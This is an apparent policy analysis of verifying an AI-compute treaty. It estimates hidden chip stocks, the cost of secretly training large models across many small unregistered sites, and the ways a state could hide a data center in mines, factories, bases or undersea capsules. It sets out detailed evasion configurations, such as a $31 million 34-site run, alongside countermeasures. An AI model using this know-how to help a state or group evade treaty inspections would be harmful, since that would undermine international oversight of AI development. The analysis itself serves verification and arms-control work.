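Companies sell very roughly 35 to 50 million desktop graphics cards a year. If 200 million are in use and the average one is about as fast as an RTX 4060, a mid-range card worth 0.06 H100e, they add up to 12 million H100e. Both inputs are guesses. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 add up to about 20 million H100e, and the total now is perhaps 50 to 65 million. Most of the graphics cards are in people's homes, and a government that tried to collect them would attract attention long before it had many.

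In September 2022 a large number of graphics cards became available at once. The cryptocurrency Ethereum had paid people to run them, then switched to a method that didn't need them. Shortly before the switch, its network was making about 900 trillion of the required calculations per second. An older AMD card such as the RX 580 could make about 30 million per second and Nvidia's RTX 3080 about 100 million, so the network was probably using between 9 and 30 million cards. Together they would equal about 200,000 H100e if all were RX 580s, or about 1.1 million if all were RTX 3080s. Most of the cards had 10 GB of memory or less. A state could have bought warehouses of them cheaply in late 2022, but owners have since sold, reused or scrapped many.

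Retired AI chips are fewer but much more useful. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022 and 121,000 A800s, a version with slower links, in the year after. Together they amount to about 100,000 H100e. Chinese customers also bought about 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Nvidia weakened the H20 to meet American rules, and the 1.5 million amount to only 224,000 H100e.

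The H100e understates how useful these chips are. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has unusually fast memory and may be better than an H100 for inference. If most of China's A100s and A800s are the 80 GB version, together they could hold nearly as much data in memory as 320,000 H100s. A state that wanted to run many copies of a stolen model would care more about memory than about rated speed.

### Supercomputers missing from the rankings

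The TOP500, the best-known list of supercomputers, appears twice a year and depends on owners submitting results. Jon Peddie Research (2026) notes that China had submitted no result on the list's main test since 2019. Then in June 2026 LineShine entered the list in first place, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Work on its hardware had started in 2023, and it draws about 42 megawatts.

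At least two other large Chinese machines are still missing from the top ten. TOP500 (2026) reported that the ten leading systems did not change in November. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes a simulation run on the newest Sunway computer, whose 102,400 processors have a combined peak of 1.4 × 10^18 operations a second on 64-bit numbers, the format the ranking uses. On paper, that should put it near the top. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes the other machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, as "exascale", which normally means at least 10^18 operations a second. It has 45,056 accelerators.

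Together, these three supercomputers are worth about 21,000 H100e, or 1% of China's stock of AI chips. At 16 bits, LineShine is worth about 11,000 H100e and the Sunway machine about 5,700. The third adds at least 4,000 if it reaches 10^18 operations per second at 64 bits and, like the other two, runs four times as fast at 16 bits. Even if there are a few more machines that nobody has described publicly, supercomputers built from Chinese processors are a small part of China's AI compute.

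American supercomputers contain more AI compute, because they use commercial AI chips. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 46,000 AMD MI300A chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. A register of AI chips would include them, but the laboratory designs nuclear weapons, so the United States would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see what the machine is doing.

### What official Chinese totals mix together

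A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, but the total is hard to interpret without the number format. It would equal about 800,000 H100e if it counts 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit operations. If it counts 32-bit operations, at which an H100 is much slower, it would equal 24 million, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by then.

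The 16-bit reading best fits ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, which is about 1.8 million H100e, excluding rented compute abroad. The match is encouraging, but the range around ChinaTalk's figure is wide, and an official total might leave out smuggled chips and include idle ones.

China's broader totals for national computing power are harder to use because they add ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers to AI chips. Owners normally rate these three kinds of machine in different number formats. By Dongarra's figures, LineShine alone performs 2.7 × 10^18 operations a second on 64-bit numbers, 11 × 10^18 on 16-bit numbers and 40 × 10^18 on 8-bit ones. A verifier that checked a declaration against such a total could be wrong by a factor of 15 even if nobody had lied, so it would need the number of chips of each model.

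### What people have trained on such hardware

Researchers have trained real models on most of these machines. A standard formula gives the approximate size of a run:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The clearest example of training on old AI chips is *RedPajama* (2024), whose team trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on V100s in the American supercomputer Summit. The larger model processed about a trillion tokens, which works out to 4 × 10^22 FLOP. V100s don't support the number format that keeps modern training stable, so the team used an older one, added a correction to prevent numerical errors and trained more cautiously, which may have made the models worse.

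Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has no AI accelerators. *CORTEX* (2024) gives the peak speed of each of its 158,976 processors as about 12 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 80 of them equal one H100. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes a Japanese-language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 13,824 of these processors, or 170 H100e. Training on about 380 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would require approval for a run of that size but would not forbid it.

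In 2022, Chinese researchers showed that BaGuaLu, their software for the newest Sunway supercomputer, could train a language model with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10^18 operations a second. The model used only a small fraction of those parameters for each token, so the parameter count overstates the achievement, and the demonstration measured speed instead of producing a useful model. Sunway's designers have since built a dedicated AI card. *SW-IntraCC* found that the card's memory and internal links were limiting language-model training, and more than doubled the efficiency of communication inside the card by rewriting the software.

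LineShine provides the best measurement of how far such machines fall short of their ratings. Tom's Hardware reports that it trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model for compressing satellite images at 1.54 × 10^18 operations a second, about 15% of its peak. About 4,400 H100s would deliver the same speed at 35% of their peak, which is less than half the number of H100s that LineShine's peak rating implies. At that speed, LineShine could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in eight days, 10^25 in two and a half months and 10^26 in two years. Language models might run better or worse than the satellite model, and the software is improving quickly. Dongarra reports that new code for attention, a central step in language models, ran almost 14 times as fast as the best earlier version.

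Supercomputers built from recent AI chips don't have this handicap. Swiss researchers trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on the national supercomputer Alps, which uses Nvidia GH200 chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes problems with data storage and the network, all of which the team solved. Apertus processed 15 trillion tokens in training, so the run took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the strictest proposed ceiling.

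There is much less evidence for gaming cards. In 2022 Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein trained a language model on a single card in a day and came close to the performance of BERT, a Google model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters. A year later another group trained a model with a billion parameters on T4s, small data-center chips that share a design with a gaming card. Both training runs were thousands of times smaller than one of 10^24 FLOP. They show that the software works but provide little evidence about a cluster of 30,000 cards.

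### Which hardware matters and what it would take to register it

| Hardware | Rated amount | Price per H100e | Time to put to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and A800s in China | 100,000 H100e | about $22,000 | weeks | power use |
| Chinese-built supercomputers | about 21,000 H100e | already paid for | days, if the software is ready | known buildings, low utilization |
| RTX 4090s | 10,000 H100e from 30,000 cards | about $4,800 | months of buying | slow links |
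| Ordinary CPUs and FPGAs | many, but slow | far above an H100 | months or years | power, price and software |

Retired AI chips deserve the most attention. They are cheap, they work with existing software, and their owners have a good excuse for getting rid of them. A state could also mix them with declared chips. Rahman notes that recent methods let different kinds of chips share one training run, so a site with 1,000 registered H100s could add 1,000 unregistered A100s and raise its rated speed by almost a third. Most old chips lack the firmware for remote location checks, so inspectors would have to count them in person.

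Registering older and weaker chips would add a lot of paperwork. Of the Nvidia chips that China bought legally, the H800s alone would take about 116,000 entries. Adding the A100s, A800s and H20s would bring the register to 1.9 million entries, nearly 17 times as many, for just under four times the compute. The task would still be manageable, because companies bought most of these chips in bulk and Nvidia has the sales records. V100s and other chips from before 2020 would be harder to trace and would add little compute.

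The limit of 16 H100e allows 50 A100s in one place, with 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s have. Rahman therefore also recommends registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or high-bandwidth memory. Rahman estimates that this would add roughly 50% to the cost of a secret 10^25 FLOP run spread over small sites. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers would stay below the limit.

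Gaming cards don't use high-bandwidth memory, so they would escape both the memory rule and any definition of an AI chip based on that memory, even though 48 RTX 4090s reach 16 H100e. Registering every card would mean tracking about 200 million of them, which people resell without any record. Having card makers and wholesalers report orders of more than about 50 top-model cards, and treating any large group of cards in one building like any other cluster, would be far cheaper. A state could get around the reporting with many small purchases, but 30,000 cards draw about 13 megawatts and somebody has to install them. The list of reportable models would also grow, since the RTX 5090, released in 2025, is already worth about 0.4 H100e.

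Supercomputers would add few entries to a verifier's list. The verifier could identify the main ones from published research, as long as it did not rely on rankings. It could also define AI chips by their speed at matrix arithmetic, so that a CPU like the LX2 counted. Checking how the machines are used would be harder. Scientists run weather forecasts, drug research and, in some countries, weapons design on them, and inspectors would have to confirm that none of the jobs was a training run without learning what the others were.

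## Judging whether many small sites can train one large model

A state could spread its hidden chips across many small sites. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not require owners to register clusters of up to 16 H100e. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, far too little to stand out by power use or heat as a large data center might. If enough of these sites could train one model together, the state could break the limit on training runs without building anything that inspectors would recognize.

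Such a network would still be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster. But it is hard to prove that chips at different sites are working on the same job. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft, points out in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny doing anything forbidden. The drafters had relied partly on ordinary internet connections being too slow for training.

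### Why training normally needs fast links

When a single cluster trains a model, its chips divide each batch of text between them, and each chip works out how the weights should change. The chips then add up their results and adjust the weights before starting the next batch, so every chip has to wait for the slowest message. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026), which describes the network in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, reports that these late messages largely determine how fast very large runs go.

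Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging one full set of changes to the parameters would take about eight days. The training run needed about 235,000 such exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

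### How low-communication training works

The remedy is to exchange less data, less often. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, and in the methods based on it, training goes in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps, from a few dozen to 500, using only the fast links inside the site.
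3. The site compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The difference is its update.
4. The site compresses the update, for instance by keeping only the largest changes and rounding them. It saves what it left out and adds that to its next update.
5. The sites exchange their updates, average them, and apply the average to the shared model. Then they start again from there.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained this way. Each site ran 30 steps in 20 minutes, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model's parameters. This shrank each update from about 290 gigabytes to 2. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

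Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second for each site in that experiment. But a site would need more than 4 gigabits a second to download 2 gigabytes from each of 19 others in 70 seconds. The limit may have applied to each of the site's eight chips.

Dozens of sites on 100-megabit links could not swap updates directly at a useful speed, so they would need a server, or a chain of sites, to combine the updates along the way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes the newest version of DiLoCo, which uses a central server called a "syncer". The syncer collects updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them and does not wait for the rest.

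### Rahman's efficiency factors

Rahman modeled how far a developer could take this while keeping every site at or below 16 H100e. The sites have connections of 100 megabits a second, and the run lasts up to 740 days, the longest worthwhile run if governments also slow AI research. Rahman starts with the operations the chips perform and multiplies them by several factors below 1:

- Sites that train alone for many steps drift apart. The factor is 1 − α × log10(*H*), where *H* is the number of steps between exchanges and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. At 50 steps the factor is about 0.91.
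- Compression makes the updates slightly inaccurate. Rahman uses 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- Averaging many copies wastes some of their training. Two copies may each descend into a different valley, and their average may lie on the hill between them. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. It falls as the number of sites grows and is usually the largest loss.
- A model too large for one site has to be split by layers among several, which pass intermediate results to each other over the internet. Compressing those results costs some accuracy too.

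The product is the local-equivalent compute, meaning the FLOP that a single cluster would need for the same training. Rahman then adjusts for model size. A small site has little memory, so it can hold only a small model, and training a small model for too long is inefficient because a better-proportioned model would reach the same quality with fewer FLOP. Rahman calls this lower FLOP count quality-adjusted compute.

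### The $31 million case

The cheapest configuration for 10^25 FLOP has 34 sites with 16 Nvidia GH200s each. A GH200 is about as fast as an H100 but has up to 144 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 34 sites × 16 | 544 |
| Cost | 544 × $28,000 × 2.02 for servers and networking | $30.7 million |
| Peak speed | 544 × 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second | 1.08 × 10^18 |
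| Peak total | × 64 million seconds (740 days) | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Operations performed | × 40% utilization | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Local-equivalent compute | × 0.37 for dispersal | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Quality-adjusted compute | × 0.625 for model size | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The 40% utilization is the rate that reproduces Rahman's result. Almost all the dispersal loss comes from averaging 34 copies, which alone gives a factor of roughly 0.4.

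A treaty limit would count the operations performed, so this project would pass 10^25 FLOP after about nine months. The model would be worse than one trained efficiently with that much compute. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for mild overtraining, because developers often deliberately train a small model for longer so that it takes less compute to run. A fair quality-adjusted figure is probably between 6.4 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

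Data might be a bigger problem than chips. A model with 160 billion parameters, the largest that fits at one of these sites, would process about 29 trillion tokens in this run, nearly twice as many as the Swiss team used for Apertus. Rahman's figures leave out the loss a state would suffer if it had to repeat text to reach that total.

Rahman also writes that even a six-month run would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. That is true of the 10^24 limit, but in six months the 34 sites would reach only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of local-equivalent compute. Reaching 10^25 in that time would take many more sites.

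### Why larger runs cost so much more

| Target | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 112 GH200s | $6.3 million | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 1,616 GH200s | $91 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
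| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Spending $3.8 billion instead of $31 million, more than 120 times as much, yields only about three times the quality-adjusted compute. In the largest case, pairs of sites split the model between them, and the links are so slow that the chips run at less than 3% of their peak speed. In one building, the same 75,296 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. The dispersed run would also need about 235 trillion tokens, far more text than anyone has collected.

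Sites this small could therefore exceed the lowest proposed limits cheaply, but they are a poor way to catch up with the leaders, because even the $3.8 billion network would produce only about a twentieth of the compute used for Grok 3.

Results also depend heavily on the speed of the links between sites. Rahman's cost estimate for 10^25 FLOP rises to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits a second and falls to $12.9 million at 1 gigabit, with 16 sites of 16 H100s. A government could fairly easily give its own sites gigabit connections, so the 100-megabit case probably understates what a state could do at this scale.

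### How much of this anyone has tested

Covenant-72B, the largest run Rahman cites, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP across at most 20 sites at a time, and at the reported pace it took about 80 days. Each site had eight Nvidia B200 chips, or 18 to 20 H100e, which made it slightly too large to avoid registration under the draft agreement.

The finished model scored about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. This result is encouraging for dispersed training, but training data have improved since Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

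Rahman's efficiency factors come mostly from smaller experiments, with up to 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The $31 million case is a fairly modest extrapolation from Covenant-72B. It has about twice as many sites and a model about twice as large, and most of its extra compute comes from running nine times as long. The 10^26 case has over 200 times as many sites, and Rahman warns of substantial uncertainty at that scale.

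A cruder estimate gives a similar answer for the $31 million case. Epoch AI notes that in published experiments, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If each eightfold increase in sites has that effect, 34 sites would need about twice the compute of a single cluster, compared with 2.7 times in Rahman's model.

Later runs have extended the method without surpassing Covenant-72B in compute. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 separate A100s in five American data centers. The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, so it gives little evidence about the quality of a finished model. Its chips ran at 31% of peak speed during training with the model split across 16 sites, about ten times the rate implied by Rahman's largest case. But each of Rahman's sites has about 50 times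 the computing speed of an Orion site and a much slower link, so a state could copy Orion's approach only with far more sites or faster connections.

Pluralis, a company that develops distributed training methods, used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards to train a model of only 7.5 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a stronger result from Google, which used larger sites to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

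Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, the first public run of 10^25 FLOP would come in early 2027. Epoch AI doubts that these projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, because they have to gather chips from volunteers and small companies. Folding@home, a volunteer protein research project, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A state can buy or requisition chips, so we can infer little about its capacity from the limits on volunteer projects.

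### Fewer, larger sites

A state that has decided to cheat also does not have to keep each site below 16 H100e. Smaller sites are easier to explain away but use chips less efficiently. Suppose the state split 10,000 hidden H100e evenly among ten buildings, each drawing about a megawatt. By Epoch AI's measurements, ten sites would need about 1.6 times the compute of one cluster for the same result. At 35% utilization, they would reach a local-equivalent 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months, with less than a seventh of the chips in Rahman's case. Each building could hold a large model, so little compute would go into overtraining.

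The drawback is that inspectors who entered any one of the ten sites would find an obvious violation. Using ten sites is probably still the better choice for a state with thousands of hidden chips. Sites of 16 H100e make most sense for a state that has a few hundred chips and only needs to exceed a low limit.

### Reinforcement learning

Rahman models pre-training because it needs the most communication. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, since much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at tasks. A site that produces attempts needs only a copy of the weights, and it sends back text. Epoch AI explains that developers can let these sites use weights two to five updates old, so that no site has to wait for the latest version.

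The startup Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. A secret project could therefore put perhaps four-fifths of its chips at scattered sites that never communicate with each other.

Sending out new weights is the slow part. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 85 minutes to download over a 100-megabit-per-second link. A model five times as large would take about seven hours. A state would want faster links or a way to send only the changes to the weights.

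Dispersed reinforcement learning is most useful to a state that already has a good model, and some good models are free to download. The draft agreement would forbid further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Ten sites of 16 H100e could reach that limit in about three weeks at 35% utilization, though a real run would take longer because chips are less busy while producing attempts. An inspector who visited most of these sites would find chips running a model, as they would during lawful inference.

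Prime Intellect ran the reinforcement learning for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. Developers who have a choice apparently still prefer central clusters, even for reinforcement learning.

### What could expose a dispersed run

Rahman rates six countermeasures, separately for private groups and for states.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against a state | Burden on everyone else |
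|---|---|---|---|
| Capping internet speeds | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | very low |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low |

Slow connections would make dispersed training very expensive. But a government would have to impose them on the whole population, and a cheating government would exempt its own sites. Monitoring traffic would not work well either. Rahman estimates that each site in a 10^25 FLOP run could stay under 40 megabits a second, less than the average American connection can upload. The data would be encrypted, and the sites could vary their traffic or route it through other servers. Monitoring the server that combines the updates would reveal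 more, since it connects to every site, but foreign inspectors would need some other clue to find it.

A chip registry works better because dispersal wastes compute and so requires more chips. But 544 chips is still few enough that, if they went missing from a declared stock of a million, inspectors would need about 5,500 random checks for a 95% chance of noticing. Those checks would find nothing if the state had smuggled the chips in, and smuggling a few thousand a year seems plausible under a working treaty.

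Rahman also suggests designing future chips to exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. This seems unlikely to stop low-communication training, which needs fast links only inside each site.

Rahman recommends limiting the memory at each site, which targets the weakness behind the quality adjustment. MIRI has added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, to the draft. The sites in the $31 million case would exceed it, because each has 16 GH200s with a total of 2,304 gigabytes. The limit reduces the largest model that fits at one site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and Rahman calculates that a state would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. MIRI says the limit nearly doubles the cost, well above the 50% increase that Rahman estimated.

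Better methods could weaken that limit. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, are trying to remove the need for each site to train the whole model, and Orion-100B already splits a model among single chips. Rahman's estimate of the extra cost may therefore soon be out of date.

### Whether dispersal multiplies the witnesses

MIRI is optimistic mainly because a dispersed project involves many people and places, any of which could reveal it. It describes tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, and concludes that a state could not keep them all secret.

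This argument depends on the size of the project. Rahman's 10^26 case has 4,706 sites, but the 10^25 case has 34 and the 10^24 case has two. If each site had a 1% chance of exposure a year, the chance that at least one was exposed over two years would be about 4% for two sites and 50% for 34, and exposure would be practically certain for 4,706.

Repair work also grows with the number of chips. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 544 chips would fail about 190 times in two years, or roughly twice a week, which a small crew could handle. The 4,706 sites would have about 36 failures a day. A state could also put a few dozen sites in military bases or ministries, where the staff already have security clearances and don't need to know what the servers do. Rahman accordingly rates whistleblower programs as weak against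 states, though strong against private groups.

Inspectors need a tip about where to look. The United States and Russia made 18 short-notice inspections of each other's nuclear facilities a year. If the 34 sites were hidden among 100,000 buildings that could hold a few racks of servers, 18 random visits would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. Once inspectors find a site, its purchase records and network connections may lead them to others.

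Inspectors would have to visit all the sites at the same time. Douillard reports that in tests, training continued after whole groups of chips dropped out, so closing ten of 34 sites would slow the project but not stop it. Each remaining site would also have a complete copy of the partly trained model, which the state could use to resume training elsewhere.

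## Judging whether a large data center can be hidden

Spreading chips over many sites wastes compute, so a state with tens of thousands of hidden chips would get more compute from them in one building. Whether it could keep that building secret depends mostly on how much power the chips draw, because they turn nearly all of it into heat that the building must release.

### Power, heat and floor space

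site power = chips × power per chip × server and network overhead × cooling overhead

One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts in a large rack. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 74% for the rest of the server and the network. Cooling and other losses add another 20% at the big cloud companies' sites and 40% elsewhere. A site with 40% losses needs about 2.9 kilowatts per chip. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the site needs about 1.2 kilowatts per H100e.

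Other chips need more power than Blackwells. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts before cooling, or 2.1 kilowatts each with cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts before cooling for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent with the same allowance for cooling. A state with only Huawei chips would therefore have to hide about two and a half times as much power as one with Blackwells for the same amount of compute.

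| Site with Blackwell chips | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, and so heat | 12 MW | 120 MW | 600 MW |
| Water, if evaporation removes all the heat | 430 tonnes a day | 4,300 tonnes a day | 22,000 tonnes a day |
| Floor area | 2,000 m² | 20,000 m² | 100,000 m² |
| Server racks | 56 | 560 | 2,800 |
| Concrete mixer loads | 125 | 1,250 | 6,250 |
| Cost without servers | $100 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |

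Floor area is scaled up from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for 10,000 H100e, and cost is based on Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt before cooling. The concrete estimate is a rough guess of half a cubic meter per square meter of floor. The smallest site is about the size of a supermarket, and its racks would fit in half a dozen trucks. The largest covers about 14 soccer fields and uses more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

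### What satellite images show

Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation outside a building usually distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Images with 50-centimeter pixels show most of this equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, though the small fans on some cooling units are visible only in finer images. Some of the equipment can also be placed indoors, as substations are in parts of the Gulf and China.

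Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling fans. At Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power use to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause errors. Analysts first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

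On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. This share doesn't measure how often the researchers would find a hidden data center, because they start from news reports, company announcements and permits, and concentrate on the largest sites, whose owners were mostly not hiding them. They also acknowledge that standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside.

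Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, and none of the sites was disguised. A search of a whole country would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million large buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 to check.

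Cooling explains the 10-megawatt limit. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e could use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100e fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

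Thermal images are most useful once someone has found the building, because many factories also give off 12 megawatts of heat and warmth alone would not identify a hidden site. SatVu, a satellite company, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that thermal images can confirm that a data center is operating, and its newest satellite has a resolution of 3.5 meters. Ordinary images can sometimes do the same. Epoch AI judged in its *Satellite Explorer* that one Horinger building was running in August 2026, partly because moving fans had left colored smears in the picture.

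### Electricity, fuel, equipment and people

Data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike offices and shops. That narrows a search of utility records, but refineries, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Inspectors could visit that many sites, but a hidden site drawing around 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

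Utility records are strong evidence when a government searches its own territory. A cheating government can falsify them, so foreign inspectors would need to check them against other evidence, such as fuel deliveries or the size of the power lines.

A state could also generate the power on site, but the fuel deliveries would leave evidence. Diesel generators at 40% efficiency would burn about 72,000 liters a day to supply 12 megawatts, or two large tanker loads. A 120-megawatt site would need 20 loads a day, so it would have to use a gas pipeline or a reactor instead. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could covertly arrange hundreds of megawatts, though not easily.

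Purchases can reveal a site before it opens. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring the equipment used to build and run data centers. Large chillers, transformers and generators come from a limited number of manufacturers, but a state with its own manufacturers could keep its orders out of foreign records.

Human sources are the one kind of evidence that concealment makes more dangerous for a cheating state. Baker and colleagues note that building underground or disguising a site would probably take more accomplices than building openly. The state can reduce the risk of exposure by telling most of them a cover story. Electricians at a supposed cold-storage warehouse need not know what the racks are for, but the technicians who install the servers will know.

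### Declared sites, bases, factories and mines

One of the best places for a state to hide chips is inside a data center it has declared. If satellite estimates of a 120-megawatt site can be off by a factor of 1.4, they could miss about 48 megawatts, enough for 40,000 H100e. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also describes secret rooms, chips in rooms that supposedly contain none, and chips that staff move during an inspection. Checking the building against its plans during construction and metering its power can counter these methods. Inspectors already have access to a declared site, so this kind of hiding is easier to counter than most.

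Military bases are harder to check. Barnett warns that states may have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to let anyone track them. A fence does not hide cooling towers or a new power line, so a rival could probably tell that a base had started using 120 megawatts, but it could not tell whether the computers inside were training a forbidden model or doing permitted military work. An agreement would need to let inspectors look for AI chips without seeing anything else.

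A state could also hide its chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. An aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts around the clock, in the same flat pattern as a data center. If the state diverted 120 megawatts to chips, the smelter would make about 75,000 fewer tonnes of metal a year, at roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. Inspectors could look for this shortfall by comparing the smelter's power use with its raw material purchases and its sales. If the state diverted only 12 megawatts, the shortfall would be about 7,500 tonnes, which the owners could blame on old equipment.

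Teague and colleagues think a disguised industrial building would be the easiest to construct, because equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and staff come and go without attracting attention. They consider underground sites, in old mines or new caverns, somewhat harder.

An underground data center still has to release its heat. To remove 120 megawatts with air that warms by 10 °C, fans would have to move about 10,000 cubic meters a second through shafts that open at the surface. Water that warms by the same amount would only have to flow at about 3 cubic meters a second, so a river or large lake would be a much better outlet. A 12-megawatt data center would need a tenth of either flow, and the ventilation of a working mine might move enough air.

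Digging a new cavern would also leave evidence. A cavern six meters high for 100,000 H100e would produce about 12,000 truckloads of broken rock, though using an existing mine would avoid most of this. Burial does not guarantee secrecy. Foreign intelligence agencies found Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, before it was running.

### Data centers under the sea

China is the only country with commercial undersea data centers, which the company Highlander runs off Hainan and Shanghai. The Hainan site consists of steel capsules about 35 meters down, with around 400 servers in each of the two newest. The Shanghai site, which is only partly submerged, was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and should reach 24 when complete. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which is more than 60 times what the Shanghai site was using and at least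 six times what it should use when complete.

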